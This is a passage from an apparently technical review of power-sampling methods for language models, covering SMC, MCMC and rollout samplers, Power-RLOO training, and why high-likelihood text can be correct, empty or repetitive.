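These figures measure waiting time, not computation. Generating 64 drafts takes about 64 times as many tokens as generating one, compared with about 14 times for Karan and Du's sampler on a typical MATH500 answer. A graphics processor with spare capacity can generate the drafts in parallel with little delay, but doing so saves less time on a busy server. *Power-SMC* calculates MCMC's computation using blocks of 64 tokens, whereas Karan and Du used 192. At ten steps per block, the smaller blocks increase the tokens generated from about 14 to about 31 times those in a single answer. If the timed baseline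 also used 64-token blocks, they account for part of the speed-up.

### Keeping more of the drafts

Resampling discards drafts with low weights, even though some may be heading for a right answer. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as *Power-SMC*, therefore replaces the resampling step with Chopthin, a rule that Gandy and Lau published in 2016. Chopthin limits the largest weight to at most η times the smallest, with η ≈ 5.83 in the paper's experiments, rather than making all weights equal. It leaves medium-weight drafts alone, splits heavy ones into copies that share the weight, and randomly discards some light ones, raising the weights of those it keeps.

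Suppose four drafts have weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The usual rule keeps each light draft with probability 4 × 0.1 = 40%. Chopthin keeps each one with probability 74% and gives a kept draft a weight of 0.135, so its average weight is still 0.1. The average weight of every draft is preserved in this way, so the method has the same target as *Power-SMC*.

Ahmadi and colleagues tested three models on five benchmarks with 32 drafts and α = 2. In 13 of the 15 combinations, Chopthin made it more likely that at least one of the final drafts was correct. But when the program returned a single draft chosen according to its weight, accuracy rose in seven combinations, fell in six and stayed the same in two. The consistent gains came from majority voting, which returns the answer supported by the most distinct drafts. With voting, the method matched or beat *Power-SMC* in 14 of 15 combinations,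 but the result is no longer a sample from the power distribution.

The largest gain over power sampling was 10.6 points, from 29.8% to 40.4% for Qwen3-4B on GPQA. Ordinary sampling scored 39.9%, so the method mostly recovered what power sampling had lost. Ahmadi and colleagues aim for variety and do not claim a speed-up.

### Choosing where to rewrite

Guo and colleagues use the entropy of the next-token distribution to avoid cuts where the next token is nearly certain. Their program skips the MCMC steps for a new block if none of its tokens has an entropy above a threshold. On HumanEval, 56.7% of blocks had low entropy throughout. In the other blocks, the program is more likely to cut shortly before high-entropy tokens.

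At each cut, it writes five candidate endings in parallel and gives each a weight w, the usual Metropolis–Hastings ratio against the current draft. It picks one in proportion to these weights and, with W as their sum, accepts it with probability

min(1, W / (W − w + 1))

If all five candidates have a ratio of 0.2, the chance of accepting is 56%, compared with 20% for a single candidate.

Guo and colleagues test two versions. One can cut anywhere in the text. The faster one rewrites only the current block, so it cannot replace an opening when later text turns out to be improbable. In the A/B example with one-token blocks, it would begin with A 30.8% of the time, the same rate as cooling.

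Both versions also omit the factor in the acceptance rule that corrects for any difference between the old and new drafts in the chance of choosing the same cut. Guo and colleagues measured this factor on MATH500 and found no systematic effect. But the version that can cut anywhere produced higher-probability text than ordinary MCMC. They call this a beneficial sharpening, though it could also be an error relative to the target or a sign that ordinary MCMC had not reached the target.

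The largest speed-up was 12.6 times, for the faster version on HumanEval with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The main accuracy scores come from single runs with the best of four entropy thresholds. When Guo and colleagues repeated the tests with eight random seeds, the gain over MCMC remained significant on MATH500, but the methods were about equal on HumanEval and GPQA.

Zhou and colleagues also cut at uncertain positions but keep the correction factor, so the target stays exact. They look for a recent rise in entropy rather than a high level, because entropy often stays high for several tokens after a decision. The probability of cutting at a position is proportional to the fourth power of the rise, so a position with twice the rise is 16 times as likely to be chosen. If entropy rises at every decision and nowhere else, the number of steps the sampler needs in their idealised tree of choices grows with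 the number of decisions, not the length of the text.

In real text, a rise in entropy is a weaker clue. Zhou and colleagues rewrote MATH500 solutions 16 times from each of several positions. The ratio of different final answers to rewrites was 0.63 for positions with the largest rises and 0.47 for those with the smallest. Their sampler still beat uniform cuts in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by a median of 0.9 points for the same number of steps.

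To help chains that get stuck, Theodoropoulos and colleagues run several at different exponents and let neighbouring chains swap drafts. A chain with a low exponent moves between drafts more freely and can pass a promising one to a chain with a high exponent. The program always accepts a swap that gives the high-exponent chain a more likely draft. If the exponents are 2 and 4 and the new draft's log-probability is 1 lower than the current draft's, the program accepts the swap with probability e⁻² ≈ 13.5%. It has already calculated the log-probabilities, so a swap needs no further pass through the model.

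### Comparing the reported results

Four of the papers report results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 at α = 4. Accuracy is in percent.

| Sampler | Cooled | MCMC | New sampler | Speed-up over MCMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, rollouts | 69.0 | 74.8 | 75.8 | 11× |
| *Power-SMC* | 69.0 | 74.8 | 76.1 | 12.5× |
| Guo and colleagues, any cut | 69.0 | 74.8 | 75.8 | 1.1–4.5× |
| Guo and colleagues, current block | 69.0 | 74.8 | 75.4 | 3.5–8.5× |
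| Zhou and colleagues | 68.3 | 73.1 | 79.0 | – |

The MCMC score in the first four rows is the one Karan and Du published. The new samplers beat it by 0.6 to 1.3 points, which is less than the sampling error of about two points on a 500-problem test. Zhou and colleagues instead ran all the methods themselves and averaged eight runs. Their versions of SMC and the rollout sampler scored 78.9% and 78.2%. On this benchmark, the three newer approaches therefore did about equally well, and all clearly beat uniform cuts.

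HumanEval scores are even harder to compare between papers. For Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary sampling, Karan and Du report 32.9% and *Power-SMC* reports 64.0%. The speed-ups also have different baselines. Guo and colleagues ran both their method and MCMC on vLLM, a fast program for serving language models, while all the timings in *Power-SMC* come from runs without a specialised engine.

### Samplers for text with an external score

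The power distribution is one of a family of target distributions formed by multiplying p(text) by a score of the complete text. For the power distribution, the score is p(text)^(α−1). Other scores might measure the quality of a translation or whether a solution is correct. These distributions are all hard to sample from because the program has to choose early tokens before it knows the final score.

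*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (Meng, Xie and Chen, 2026) mentions two important precursors. Twisted SMC (Stephen Zhao and colleagues, 2024) guides a population of drafts with a trained function, called the twist, that estimates how well a partial text will score once complete. QUEST (Faria and colleagues, 2024) applies Metropolis–Hastings to machine translation and guides the chain with a learned measure of translation quality. The ideal twist for a partial text is the average score of its possible completions. If the score is p(text)^(α−1), this average is p(prefix)^(α−1) times the continuation factor, which is why some papers on power sampling call that factor the twist. Ji and colleagues in effect estimate this factor from rollouts instead of training a function.

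Later methods combine these ideas. Puri and colleagues (2025) use a reward model to guide a population of drafts. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues (2026) multiply the power distribution by an external reward and sample from the result with SMC. Guo and colleagues point out that needing this reward limits the method to tasks whose answers can be checked reliably. Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a version that needs no reward and adds estimates of future value to the drafts' weights.

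Meng and colleagues compute their score from the model's internal states. They convert the state at several layers into next-token probabilities and, for each token, record the first of these layers where the entropy is low. A text's depth score, D, is the average of this layer over all tokens, as a fraction of the network's depth. They then run MCMC on p(text)⁴ × exp(5 × D), because they found that correct answers tend to reach low entropy at later layers. However, given one correct and one incorrect answer, D is higher for the correct one only about 60% of the time.

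Meng and colleagues report that the depth score improved on ordinary power sampling in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median gain of about 4 points. The size of the gain is surprising because D lies between 0 and 1, so the extra term cannot outweigh a log-probability difference of more than 1.25, and complete answers often differ by much more. Meng and colleagues suggest that the small preference adds up over many MCMC steps.

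## Do the samplers reach the power distribution, and do the gains depend on it?

Most of these samplers come with a proof that they reach the power distribution given enough steps, drafts or rollouts. In October 2026, Talwar and colleagues argued that the samplers fall far short of it with realistic amounts of computation. They also argued that this hardly matters, because the gains come from picking out likely texts rather than from sampling in the right proportions. Their evidence that the samplers fall short is better than their evidence that this hardly matters.

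### How close the samplers get

Talwar and colleagues found that, as α grows, the MCMC acceptance ratio depends more on the factor that compares the probabilities of the new and old texts, and less on the correction for the proposal. Over 400 steps, their chains came to resemble hill climbing, which accepts a new text only if it is more likely than the old one.

How far this applies to Karan and Du's sampler depends on the proposal, which Talwar and colleagues do not specify for this test. If the base model generates new endings at its ordinary temperature, the correction offsets only a quarter of the first factor's logarithm at α = 4. With Karan and Du's lower-temperature proposal, the two factors largely cancel and leave the ratio of normalisers. A chain that rarely moves has not necessarily failed. At α = 4, the power distribution gives a text about 55 times the weight of one whose log-probability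 is 1 lower, so even a correct chain would stay at very likely texts for long periods.

Zhou and colleagues provide a more direct test, although they did not design it as one. Their sampler has the same target as Karan and Du's, so with enough steps both would produce equally likely texts. After ten steps per block on MATH500, Zhou and colleagues' sampler produced more likely texts, so at least one of the two had not converged. They also had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, label a sample of the cuts without information about which sampler had made them. The solution could have taken a substantively different step at 5.6% of the uniform cuts, compared with 19.6% of the cuts made by their sampler.

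For SMC, Talwar and colleagues tracked the effective sample size of 64 drafts at α = 4. It fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens, as if eight drafts shared all the weight equally. By the end of generation, the 64 drafts descended from only 6 distinct prefixes. A draft's log-weight is (1 − α) times the sum of the Rényi entropies along its path. If the log-weights are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation of only about 0.48 in those sums is enough to cut the effective sample size to an eighth.

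*Power-SMC* increases α gradually to limit this collapse. Talwar and colleagues do not mention doing so, so their figures may show the sampler at its worst. Shared ancestry is also normal within a single SMC run. If someone takes one answer from each run, the answers need to vary correctly between runs, and the number of prefixes in one run does not measure that.

Their other evidence on SMC comes from running the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the first MATH500 question. The log-probabilities of the SMC samples fell in nearly the same narrow band at α = 1.5, 2 and 4, whereas samples from the power distribution should have higher log-probabilities as α rises. But this is only one question, and if the samples came from a single run, their shared ancestry would make the band narrow anyway.

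Talwar and colleagues object to rollouts because the single most likely rollout dominates each estimate of the continuation factor, so the sampler tends to choose a candidate whose rollouts happened to include an unusually likely one. They did not include the rollout sampler in their experiments, so they did not measure how much this affects its answers.

### Keeping the likeliest drafts

To test whether the SMC weights matter, Talwar and colleagues replaced them with a cruder rule called Best-of-N with resampling. This method samples 16 drafts at temperature 1/4. Every 64 tokens, it keeps the four with the highest log-probability under the base model and copies them to bring the total back to 16. The rule is not designed to give each draft its correct share under the power distribution.

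They also tested ordinary Best-of-N on complete cooled answers, scoring each answer by either its total log-probability or its average log-probability per token. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Base" and "Instruct" are the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and "Phi" is Phi-3.5-mini-instruct.

| Method | MATH500, Base | MATH500, Instruct | MATH500, Phi | GPQA, Base | GPQA, Instruct | GPQA, Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
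| Ordinary | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 | 28.6 | 35.9 | 29.1 |
| Cooled | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 | 31.4 | 35.1 | 29.4 |
| *Power-SMC* | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 | 31.9 | 35.8 | 28.0 |
| Best-of-N, total | 62.6 | 75.9 | 43.8 | 32.2 | 36.5 | 28.6 |
| Best-of-N, average | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 | 32.2 | 36.5 | 28.7 |
| Best-of-N with resampling | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 | 29.7 | 32.6 | 26.5 |

On MATH500, the crude rule does almost as well as *Power-SMC*. For the base model, it gains 6.9 points over cooling, compared with 7.5 for *Power-SMC*, so sampling in the right proportions can't explain much of *Power-SMC*'s gain. Ordinary Best-of-N does worse. It gains 4.1 points over cooling when it selects by average log-probability, and scores slightly below cooling when it selects by total log-probability.

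On GPQA, by contrast, Best-of-N with resampling scores below cooling for all three models, by 1.7 to 2.9 points, and below *Power-SMC* by 1.5 to 3.2. Talwar and colleagues emphasise that Best-of-N with average log-probability beats *Power-SMC* for every model, but only by 0.3 to 0.7 points. On 198 questions, that is a difference of about half a question to one and a half, which is noise.

Other groups found that power samplers beat ordinary Best-of-N by more. *Power-SMC* compares its 64 drafts with the likeliest of 64 complete answers from the base model. For Qwen2.5-7B, SMC scored 71.5% and Best-of-N 67.0% on MATH500, and 78.1% and 65.9% on HumanEval. Zhou and colleagues gave Best-of-N at least as many tokens as their MCMC sampler had used on the same question, and selected by average log-probability:

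| Model and benchmark | Cooled | Best-of-N, ordinary samples | Best-of-N, cooled samples | Zhou and colleagues' MCMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 69.5 | 75.7 | 74.4 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 56.5 | 49.1 | 61.0 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH500 | 77.6 | 78.2 | 74.4 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, HumanEval | 72.3 | 68.4 | 74.7 | 77.8 |

MCMC's leads on MATH500 are statistically significant for both models. With Qwen3-8B-Base, choosing the most likely of several low-temperature answers did worse than choosing one at random on MATH500, but better on HumanEval. Selecting complete answers by their likelihood is therefore not equivalent to power sampling. But neither group tested the resampling version, the one that came close to *Power-SMC*, so the central comparison in Talwar and colleagues' argument rests only on their own experiment.

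### Training towards the target

A sampler that misses the power distribution cannot show whether the distribution itself is worth reaching. Talwar and colleagues therefore trained models towards it with a method they call Power-RLOO, after REINFORCE leave-one-out, a standard reinforcement-learning estimator. For a trained model q, each token has the cost

log q(token | prefix) − α × log p(token | prefix)

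Summing this per-token quantity over a text and averaging over texts from q gives KL(q ‖ p_α) − log S, where p_α is the power distribution and S its normaliser. Apart from sign and scale, this expression is Huang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning objective, so it has the same optimum. For each token, the program sums the same quantity over that token and all later ones, then subtracts the average of the corresponding sums at that position in the other sampled answers. It makes the token more likely if the result is negative and less likely if it is positive.

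The program always samples at temperature 1/α, so training starts from the cooled model and the added parameters only have to learn the continuation factor. In the four-sequence example at α = 2, they would have to lower the score of token B relative to A by ½ × log 3 = 0.55. Each token's penalty is initially −log Z_t, so training first favours tokens that lead to more predictable text, as the SMC weights do.

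They trained in four stages, with α at 1.5, 2, 3 and 4. Each stage had 200 steps of 320 answers, which made 256,000 answers across all four stages. At α = 4, the instruction-tuned Qwen reached 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, the best scores of any method they tested. Phi reached 43.6% on MATH500, 1.9 points above cooling but 3.0 below *Power-SMC*, and 29.2% on GPQA. The base model collapsed to very short answers and has no score.

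Talwar and colleagues conclude that targeting the power distribution accurately helps only when the model is already well suited to the task. On GPQA, their table shows Power-RLOO ahead of Best-of-N by 4.5 points for Qwen and 0.5 for Phi, the only two models with scores, but their text says that Best-of-N beats even Power-RLOO. The error matters because the Qwen result is the paper's best evidence that the power distribution is worth reaching.

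That evidence is limited, however. The 4.5-point lead amounts to about nine questions and comes from a single training run. Talwar and colleagues also capped answers at 1,564 tokens, whereas Zhou and colleagues allowed 6,144 on GPQA. If training shortened the answers, fewer would have reached the cap, and accuracy could have risen without better reasoning.

It is also unclear how close Power-RLOO came to its target. The average cost includes the unknown log S, so a falling cost shows that the model is getting closer but not how far it still has to go. The divergence can also be small when the model misses much of the target. If a model never produced the sequences that hold half of the power distribution's probability, but matched the relative probabilities of the rest perfectly, its divergence would be only log 2 = 0.69. The direct comparison with *Power-SMC* again consists of log-probabilities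 from one MATH500 question.

### Why the base model's answers became short

Talwar and colleagues attribute the collapse to the target, because shorter texts usually have higher probabilities. They argue that SMC and Best-of-N avoid it "precisely because they fail to converge". But in the note to their table, they also describe the collapse as a lack of convergence, which would make it a failure of training. They do not report a comparison of the average cost before and after the collapse, which would help decide between these explanations because a lower cost means a model closer to the power distribution.

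A rough calculation supports their first explanation. Tomihari and Sato's power samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an average log-probability of −0.077 per token, and Karan and Du's averaged 679 tokens, so a typical sample has a log-probability of about −52. If every long answer has this same probability p, each one's weight at α = 4 is p × p³, where p³ is about e⁻¹⁵⁷. The long answers' probabilities add up to at most 1, so their total weight is at most about e⁻¹⁵⁷.

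One short reply with a probability of 10⁻¹⁷ would weigh about as much. A ten-token reply has that probability if its tokens average 2% each, so the model very probably gives some short replies a much higher probability. If so, the exact power distribution at α = 4 consists almost entirely of short replies, and the long answers the samplers return are not typical of it. Even if the long answers had a log-probability of −30, a short reply with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰ would be enough.

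The samplers miss these replies because they seldom propose them. If a token has a 1% chance and another token is nearly certain, cooling at α = 4 reduces that 1% to about one in 100 million. An MCMC chain would probably accept a short reply if it proposed one, but it has almost no chance of doing so in ten steps per block.

This also complicates the result for the instruction-tuned Qwen. Power-RLOO learns only from texts written by the model being trained. If that model almost never writes a bare answer, training cannot show how much weight the power distribution gives it. Talwar and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning protects a model from the collapse by making it strongly favor answers of a reasonable length. This could work because the power distribution itself favors full answers, or only because training never sampled the short ones. In the second case, the best scores in the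 study also came from a model that had not reached the power distribution.

### Mild sharpening and pass@k

For the instruction-tuned Qwen on MATH500, stronger sharpening with Power-RLOO lowered pass@k, as expected when answers become more alike. But at α = 1.5, pass@k at large k exceeded the original model's. Talwar and colleagues take this as a sign that mild sharpening brings out reasoning the model rarely shows in ordinary sampling.

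The lower sampling temperature could also explain this result. Power-RLOO samples at temperature 1/α, so the model trained at α = 1.5 also runs at 0.67, and this alone removes some random errors. Testing the original model at 0.67 would separate the two effects, but the pass@k comparison does not include that test.

SMC did poorly in the same test, partly because Talwar and colleagues took all k answers from a single run. *Power-SMC* instead reports pass@k from independent samples. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its method reached about 98% on MATH500 at k = 16, while GRPO levelled off near 90%. The method's curve nearly matched MCMC's. The paper takes this as confirmation that both methods sample from the same distribution, but two samplers can solve the same share of problems while producing very different texts.

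### Does a closer approximation raise accuracy?

Karan and Du expected their sampler to end up further from its target with fewer MCMC steps. On MATH500, the first two steps per block raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, and the next eight together added no more than that. Accuracy was also about the same for every α of 2 or more. Zhou and colleagues attribute their sampler's higher accuracy to faster mixing, but it also produced more likely texts, so the result fits Talwar and colleagues' explanation too.

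*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) tested the SMC and rollout samplers and six other decoding methods on six benchmarks. Across these methods, settings that produced likelier text lowered accuracy about as often as they raised it. These settings included using more drafts in SMC, from 8 up to 32, which should bring it closer to the power distribution. No method reliably beat cooling at temperature 1/4, even with each method's best setting chosen after the fact.

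The samplers did best on MATH500, the source of most evidence for power sampling. MATH500 was also the only one of the six benchmarks where the more likely answers to the same question tended on average to be correct. In Zhou and colleagues' reruns on GPQA with Qwen2.5-7B, cooling scored 29.5%, Karan and Du's MCMC 29.4%, SMC 28.8% and rollouts 27.5%.

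## When does high likelihood mean a correct answer, and when does it mean bad text?

Sharpening raises accuracy on a question if the correct responses are, on average, more likely under the model than the wrong ones, and lowers it if they are less likely. Tomihari and Sato give an exact formula for how accuracy changes as α rises.

### The covariance identity

Take a single prompt. Let r(y) be 1 if response y is correct and 0 if it is wrong, let p_α be the power distribution, and let S be its normaliser. Then

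log p_α(y) = α log p(y) − log S

The derivative of log S with respect to α is the sum of p(y)^α × log p(y), divided by S. This is the average of log p under the power distribution, which we can call m. A small increase in α therefore changes the probability of y at the rate

p_α(y) × (log p(y) − m)

Responses with an above-average log-probability gain, and the others lose. Multiplying by r(y) and adding up over all responses gives

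rate of change of accuracy = average under p_α of r(y) × (log p(y) − m)

The right-hand side is the covariance of correctness and log-probability under p_α. Since r is either 0 or 1, it can also be written with the current accuracy a:

covariance = a × (1 − a) × (mean log p of correct responses − mean log p of wrong responses)

If the model is always right or always wrong on a question, a × (1 − a) is zero and sharpening doesn't change its accuracy. Otherwise, whether accuracy rises or falls depends only on the difference between the two means.

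In the earlier example with four sequences, suppose A1 is the only correct response. Its log-probability is 0.69 higher than that of each other response, so at α = 1, accuracy rises at a rate of 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.69 = 0.17 per unit of α. Accuracy goes from 40% at α = 1 to 57.1% at α = 2 and 84.2% at α = 4. If A1 is instead the only wrong response, accuracy falls from 60% to 42.9% and then 15.8% at the same values of α.

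The covariance can change sign as the distribution sharpens. Suppose a model gives a correct solution with probability 0.2, a plausible wrong one with probability 0.25, and 55 garbled ones with probability 0.01 each.

| α | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.0% | 37.0% | 29.1% | 14.4% | 0% |

Mild sharpening mostly removes the garbled solutions, which raises accuracy. Once they are gone, further sharpening moves probability from the correct solution to the plausible wrong one. The covariance in ordinary samples therefore predicts the effect of a small increase in α, but not necessarily the effect of raising it to 4.

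### Testing the identity

Tomihari and Sato checked the identity on MATH500 with artificial rewards. They hashed each completion to get a number unrelated to its quality, then mixed that number with the completion's log-probability per token, in proportions that made the correlation between reward and likelihood range from positive to negative. The gain in reward from power sampling grew roughly linearly with the covariance. This is a weak test, because sampling cannot systematically favour a hash value. Any gain has to come from the likelihood part of the reward, so a linear relationship is almost guaranteed once power sampling raises likelihood.

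The identity also explains the result for their network with random weights, where power sampling raised the mean log-probability per token from −13.41 to −12.37 but left accuracy at zero. Every answer was wrong, so correctness did not vary and its covariance with log-probability was zero. This control cannot show that sharpening harms accuracy, because accuracy was already zero.

Another of their results is more informative about real answers. They generated four completions per problem and picked the one with the highest log-probability per token. The table compares the accuracy of these picks with the average accuracy of all four completions, in percent.

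| Benchmark and model | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: likeliest | Power-sampled: average | Power-sampled: likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8 | 68.0 | 71.4 | 74.2 |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 57.8 | 70.6 | 67.6 |
| MATH500, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 44.9 | 47.6 | 51.3 | 49.2 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.0 | 38.4 | 53.8 | 56.1 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 32.6 | 37.8 | 57.3 | 56.7 |
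| HumanEval, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 54.9 | 56.1 | 71.2 | 73.2 |

Among ordinary samples, the most likely completion was more accurate in all six cases, by 1.2 to 17.2 points. Among power samples, it was better in three cases and worse in three, by at most 3 points. This suggests the covariance is positive at α = 1 and close to zero by α = 4, which would explain why Karan and Du found about the same accuracy for every α of 2 or more. Tomihari and Sato also ran a version of the sampler for Qwen2.5-Math-7B that accepts a change only if it makes the text more likely, which corresponds to an infinite α. It scored 72.8% on MATH500, close to the 71.4% at α = 4. But the evidence is indirect, because the selection uses log-probability per token and the samples only approximate the power distribution.

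### Different questions and different answers

The identity compares responses to the same question. Likelihood can also predict correctness across different questions, but this doesn't help sharpening. Suppose a model always answers an easy question correctly, with a log-probability of −10, and always answers a hard one wrongly, with a log-probability of −60. Likelihood then predicts correctness perfectly across the two questions, but sharpening doesn't change the model's accuracy on either one.

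Zenn and Geiping measured both relationships. To compare across questions, they pooled a benchmark's responses, sorted them by log-probability into ten equal-sized groups, and compared the groups' accuracy. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the correlation between log-probability and accuracy was nearly perfect on MATH500. It was weaker but still positive on HumanEval and on three sets of science, medical and general-knowledge questions, and negative on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

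The correlation between likelihood and correctness depended mainly on the benchmark and on whether the model was post-trained, and hardly at all on the decoding method. Post-trained models mostly showed positive correlations, including a small one on IFEval. Across all combinations of benchmark, model and method, the correlation tended to be stronger where accuracy was higher, with a coefficient of 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones.

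Much of this disappeared when they compared answers to the same question. They drew 32 responses to each question at temperature 1/4 and correlated likelihood with correctness within each set. On every benchmark except MATH500, the correlations were spread about evenly on both sides of zero. They varied widely but tended to be more positive for questions the model usually answered correctly. The covariance identity therefore suggests that sharpening beyond temperature 1/4 would bring little average gain on the five benchmarks other than MATH500. In Zenn and Geiping's tests, no method reliably beat that temperature.

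They measured models of up to about 8 billion parameters and responses of up to 3,072 tokens. They kept only prompts that got non-empty responses, so their correlations leave out the most extreme cases of short, likely text.

### Confident errors

There are two reasons to expect correct answers to be more likely than wrong ones. Most training text is correct, and there are usually many ways to get a problem wrong, so the probability of error is spread over many responses. But a common misconception can concentrate probability on one wrong answer, and sharpening then makes the model give that answer more often.

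Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, looked for such errors on GPQA Diamond, using 64 answers per question from an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. He measured each answer's margin, the log-probability of the chosen option letter minus that of the best alternative. Even for answers that differed from the model's most common answer to the question, the median margin was at least 20.4. At that margin, the chosen letter is over 700 million times as probable as the next one. By the time the model writes the letter, the preceding reasoning has practically determined the choice, so sharpening that last token does almost nothing.

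The margins follow the same pattern as Zenn and Geiping's correlations. Across questions, the share of answers with a margin above 10 was 5.9 percentage points higher among correct answers than wrong ones (95% interval 1.6 to 9.9). Within a question, the difference was −1.4 points (−5.0 to 2.2), which is consistent with no relationship. These results come from one model, and Bahuguna added them after the paper's peer review.

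He also tested majority voting, which sharpens the distribution of final answers instead of whole texts. Compared with a single answer, voting over 64 samples lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a minority of questions gained a lot. For Qwen, the largest gain on a single question was 66 points and the largest loss was 47.

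| Subject | Questions | Voting hurts, Qwen2.5-7B | Voting hurts, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 93 | 66.7% | 68.8% |
| Physics | 86 | 50.0% | 67.4% |
| Biology | 19 | 36.8% | 42.1% |

Agreement between samples poorly predicted which questions would benefit. On the questions where Qwen's answers agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama, it was right 28.6% of the time, barely better than guessing among four options. Both models are small, and these questions are very hard for them. Qwen3.5-9B gets about 82% of GPQA Diamond right with ordinary sampling, so it presumably makes its confident errors on fewer and harder questions.

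### Why the likeliest text can be empty

The identity holds for any property of a text, not only correctness. For example, as α rises, the average length changes at a rate equal to the covariance of length and log-probability. This covariance is usually negative, since longer texts tend to be less likely.

Suppose a model gives an empty reply with probability 0.01. Each of its other replies is 100 tokens long and has probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0000266, equivalent to 0.9 per token. These replies have a total probability of 0.99, so there are about 37,000 of them. At α = 4, the empty reply has a weight of 0.01⁴ = 10⁻⁸, while the others have a combined weight of 0.99 × 0.0000266³, or about 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁴. That is about two millionths of the empty reply's weight, so the power distribution almost always returns the empty reply.

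The empty reply already has half the probability at α = 1.78, well below 4, and would have half at α = 1.08 if the other replies were 600 tokens long. Token-level cooling, by contrast, almost eliminates the empty reply if all the other replies open with the same word.

Researchers in machine translation ran into this problem years before power sampling. Translation programs commonly use beam search, which extends several partial translations at once and keeps only the most likely ones at each step. A bad result can come from either a search error, where the search missed the most likely translation, or a model error, where the model gave a bad translation a higher probability than a good one.

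Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, separated search errors from model errors by using an exact search for the most likely translation. This search is feasible because adding tokens never makes a text more likely, so the program can abandon any partial translation that is already less likely than the best complete one found so far. On a standard English–German test set, beam search missed the most likely translation for most sentences, even when it kept 100 candidates at each step. But for more than half of the sentences, the most likely translation was empty. When they imposed a minimum length, they found that the empty translations resulted from a general bias towards short translations.

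Better search could therefore make translations worse. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows this for an English–German model. The model's score for overlap with human translations peaked when beam search kept ten candidates. With more candidates, the score fell and the translations became shorter than the human ones. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that these models needed "just the right amount of beam search errors". Karan and Du's sampler may also benefit from its errors, since Talwar and colleagues saw a base model collapse to very short answers when they trained it towards the power distribution.

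### Repetitive and unrepresentative text

Text with high likelihood can also be long and repetitive. Once a model has repeated a passage a few times, the next repetition becomes easy to predict. If each token in the loop has probability 0.999, 3,000 of them lower the log-probability by only about 3, while a typical power-sampled MATH500 solution has a total log-probability of about −52. If the loop runs until the length limit, its total also doesn't include the end marker, which may be unlikely in the middle of a repeated passage.

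Zenn and Geiping cite several earlier studies in which beam search produced repetitive text. Newer models can still produce such text. On AIME, Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling nearly doubled the share of Qwen3-4B-Base's responses that ended in repetition. The power distribution may favour these loops, but the sampler's low-temperature proposals could also produce them.

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020), Holtzman and colleagues found that searching for the most likely continuation in open-ended writing gave bland and repetitive text. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2021), Hugh Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate generated text and found that ratings rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell. They called this the likelihood trap.

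Eikema and Aziz argued in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) that a translation model's most likely output has so little of the total probability that it is a poor guide to what the model usually writes. For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely result of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but this happens only about once in 38,000 attempts. A typical result includes about ten tails. Sharpening with α = 4 reduces the chance of tails on each toss from 10% to 0.015%, so 98.5% of results are 100 heads.

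Whether losing the tails helps depends on what they contain. In a calculation, an unlikely token is often a mistake, and one mistake can ruin everything after it. The reader also needs only one correct solution, however predictable its wording. Code is similar, since one wrong symbol can make a program fail its tests. In a story or an essay, the unlikely tokens include the names, details and turns of phrase that make the text worth reading, so removing them makes it dull.

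Following an instruction can also require unlikely text, such as a paragraph without commas. This may partly explain the negative correlations on IFEval. Zenn and Geiping suggest that the base model may have seen too few examples of instruction-following, which would fit the change in sign after post-training.

The division between mathematics and writing is only a rough guide, because a model can assign high likelihood to a wrong solution to a hard mathematics problem or to the right answer to a factual question in plain prose.

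### What length normalisation changes

A common remedy for short outputs is length normalisation, which divides a text's log-probability by its number of tokens. The empty reply in the example has only one token, the end marker, so its average is log 0.01 = −4.6. The other replies average about −0.1 per token, so they now score higher than the empty reply.

In Talwar and colleagues' Best-of-N tests, selecting answers by the average instead of the total raised the base Qwen2.5-7B model's MATH500 score by 4.6 points. The gain was at most 1.1 points for the two instruction-tuned models, and there was almost no gain on GPQA. Averaging therefore seems to matter most for a base model, which hasn't been trained to know when to end an answer.

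But a length-normalised score does not correspond to a power of p, because dividing log-probability by length can change which of two texts ranks higher, and raising p to a positive power never does. For example, a 10-token answer with an average token probability of 0.5 is 37 times as likely as a 100-token answer with an average of 0.9, yet the longer answer has the better normalised score.

The same is true in training. With the total log-probability as the reward and a penalty of strength β, the optimum is p raised to the power 1 + 1/β. If the reward is the average over T tokens, the optimum is proportional to

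p(y)^(1 + 1/(β × T))

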